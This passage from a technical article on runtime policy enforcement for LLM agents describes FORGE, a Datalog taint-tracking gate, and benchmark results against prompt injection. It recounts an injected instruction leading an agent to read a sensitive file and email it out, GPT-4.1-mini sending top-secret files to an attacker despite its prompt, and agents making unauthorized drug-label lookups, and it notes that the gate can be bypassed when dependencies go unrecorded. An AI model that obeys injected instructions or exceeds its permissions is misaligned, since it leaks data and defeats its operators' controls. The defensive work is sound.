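3. The agent follows the instruction and reads an internal file, which FORGE labels as sensitive.
4. The agent tries to send an email to an outside address. FORGE checks the email's history before the email tool runs.

The policy is in Datalog, a language for rules about facts. The symbol ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

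```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The first line labels untrusted input "tainted", and the second extends that label to everything that depends on the input, directly or indirectly. Two similar rules define "HasSecret". The email depends on both the untrusted document and the sensitive file, so the last line blocks it. An email that depended only on a public document would go through.

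FORGE treats each message from the model as depending on everything in the conversation the model received. The labels therefore show that an input could have influenced an action, not that it did. If the lender labeled religion as protected and blocked every decision that depends on it, FORGE would block all decisions by a model that had read the full application, including fair ones. Schneider noted the same limitation in 2000, when he wrote that monitors said to prevent information flow really enforce a stricter rule. The lender could combine the two methods by having the model decide from an edited application and using the gate to confirm that nothing with the protected label reached the model.

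As with LeanGuard, the guarantee holds only if every action the policy covers passes through FORGE and the recorded facts are correct. In FORGE, those facts include the dependencies, so it may allow a forbidden action if the graph is missing a dependency.

When both conditions hold, FORGE can prevent violations that instructions do not. In one test, a system of several GPT-4.1 agents needed a supervisor's approval before looking up drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized lookups in 15 runs. With it, they made none, and all 15 final answers were correct either way. In another test, GPT-4.1-mini sent top-secret files to an attacker in all five attempts, even though its prompt forbade it. It sent none when FORGE was in use.

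FORGE enforced rules such as the cancellation policy on τ²-bench's customer-service tasks. The average success rate across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained the most in consistency, with the share of airline tasks it completed in all four attempts rising from 34% to 62%. Gemini fell from 76% to 68% on the same measure. The checks typically took less than a millisecond.

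Broad rules about influence cost much more. Palumbo and colleagues compared several defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain an attacker's instructions. They used GPT-4o, now an old model, and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. One defense was a policy from FIDES, an earlier system that combines the labels of everything the model has seen. It forbids any consequential action once the context contains untrusted content. FORGE's own policy checks whether the user requested the action and where its target came from:

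| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool list filtered for the request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE's policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FIDES's policy, run in FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The attack figures include some attempts that FORGE blocked. Without those, the rates for the last two rows are 0.2% and 0.3%. The remaining attacks affected the agent's final text, which FORGE did not check in this test. FORGE's policy preserved nearly twice as many ordinary tasks as FIDES's because it examines individual actions. But *SPA* notes that with such detailed rules, the guarantee depends on someone writing each tool's policy correctly.

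### Where each kind of rule belongs

Some rules can be enforced in more than one place. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery system that restricts agents in advance. Each agent sees only the tools for its role, and a fixed graph determines which steps can follow which. A gate that keeps a record of earlier events, like LeanGuard, can enforce the same rules while leaving the agent more freedom. The table below shows where the main guarantee can come from, assuming that the operator has encoded the rule correctly and that every action passes through the gate.

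| Kind of rule | Example | Where to enforce it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Never reveal another customer's records | Input control | An agent can't reveal data that it never receives and can't look up, whereas a check on its text may miss a paraphrase. If the agent needs the data, provenance tracking can limit where it sends them. |
| Permission | Only billing agents may issue refunds | Both | The operator can withhold a tool from agents that never need it. A gate is necessary when permission depends on the particular case. |
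| Numerical limits | No cancellation after 24 hours without another valid ground | Output check | A program can compare the call and the record with the limit. A rule in the prompt only makes violations less likely. |
| Order of steps | Verify the customer's identity before changing a booking | Output check | A gate with a record of earlier events can block a step that comes too soon. It can't make the agent take the next one. |
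| Required disclosure | Give reasons with every rejection | Output check for omissions, neither for the duty to act | A program can hold back an incomplete letter, but other software or a person has to act if the agent sends nothing. |
| Non-discrimination | Religion must not affect a loan decision | Input control for direct use, neither for proxies | Deleting the attribute prevents direct use. Finding the effects of proxies requires comparisons across many cases, and someone must decide which effects are acceptable. |
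| Truth about the world | The customer really booked 30 hours ago | Neither | The model and the validator both rely on records, so an output can match a wrong record. Someone has to check the record against its source. |
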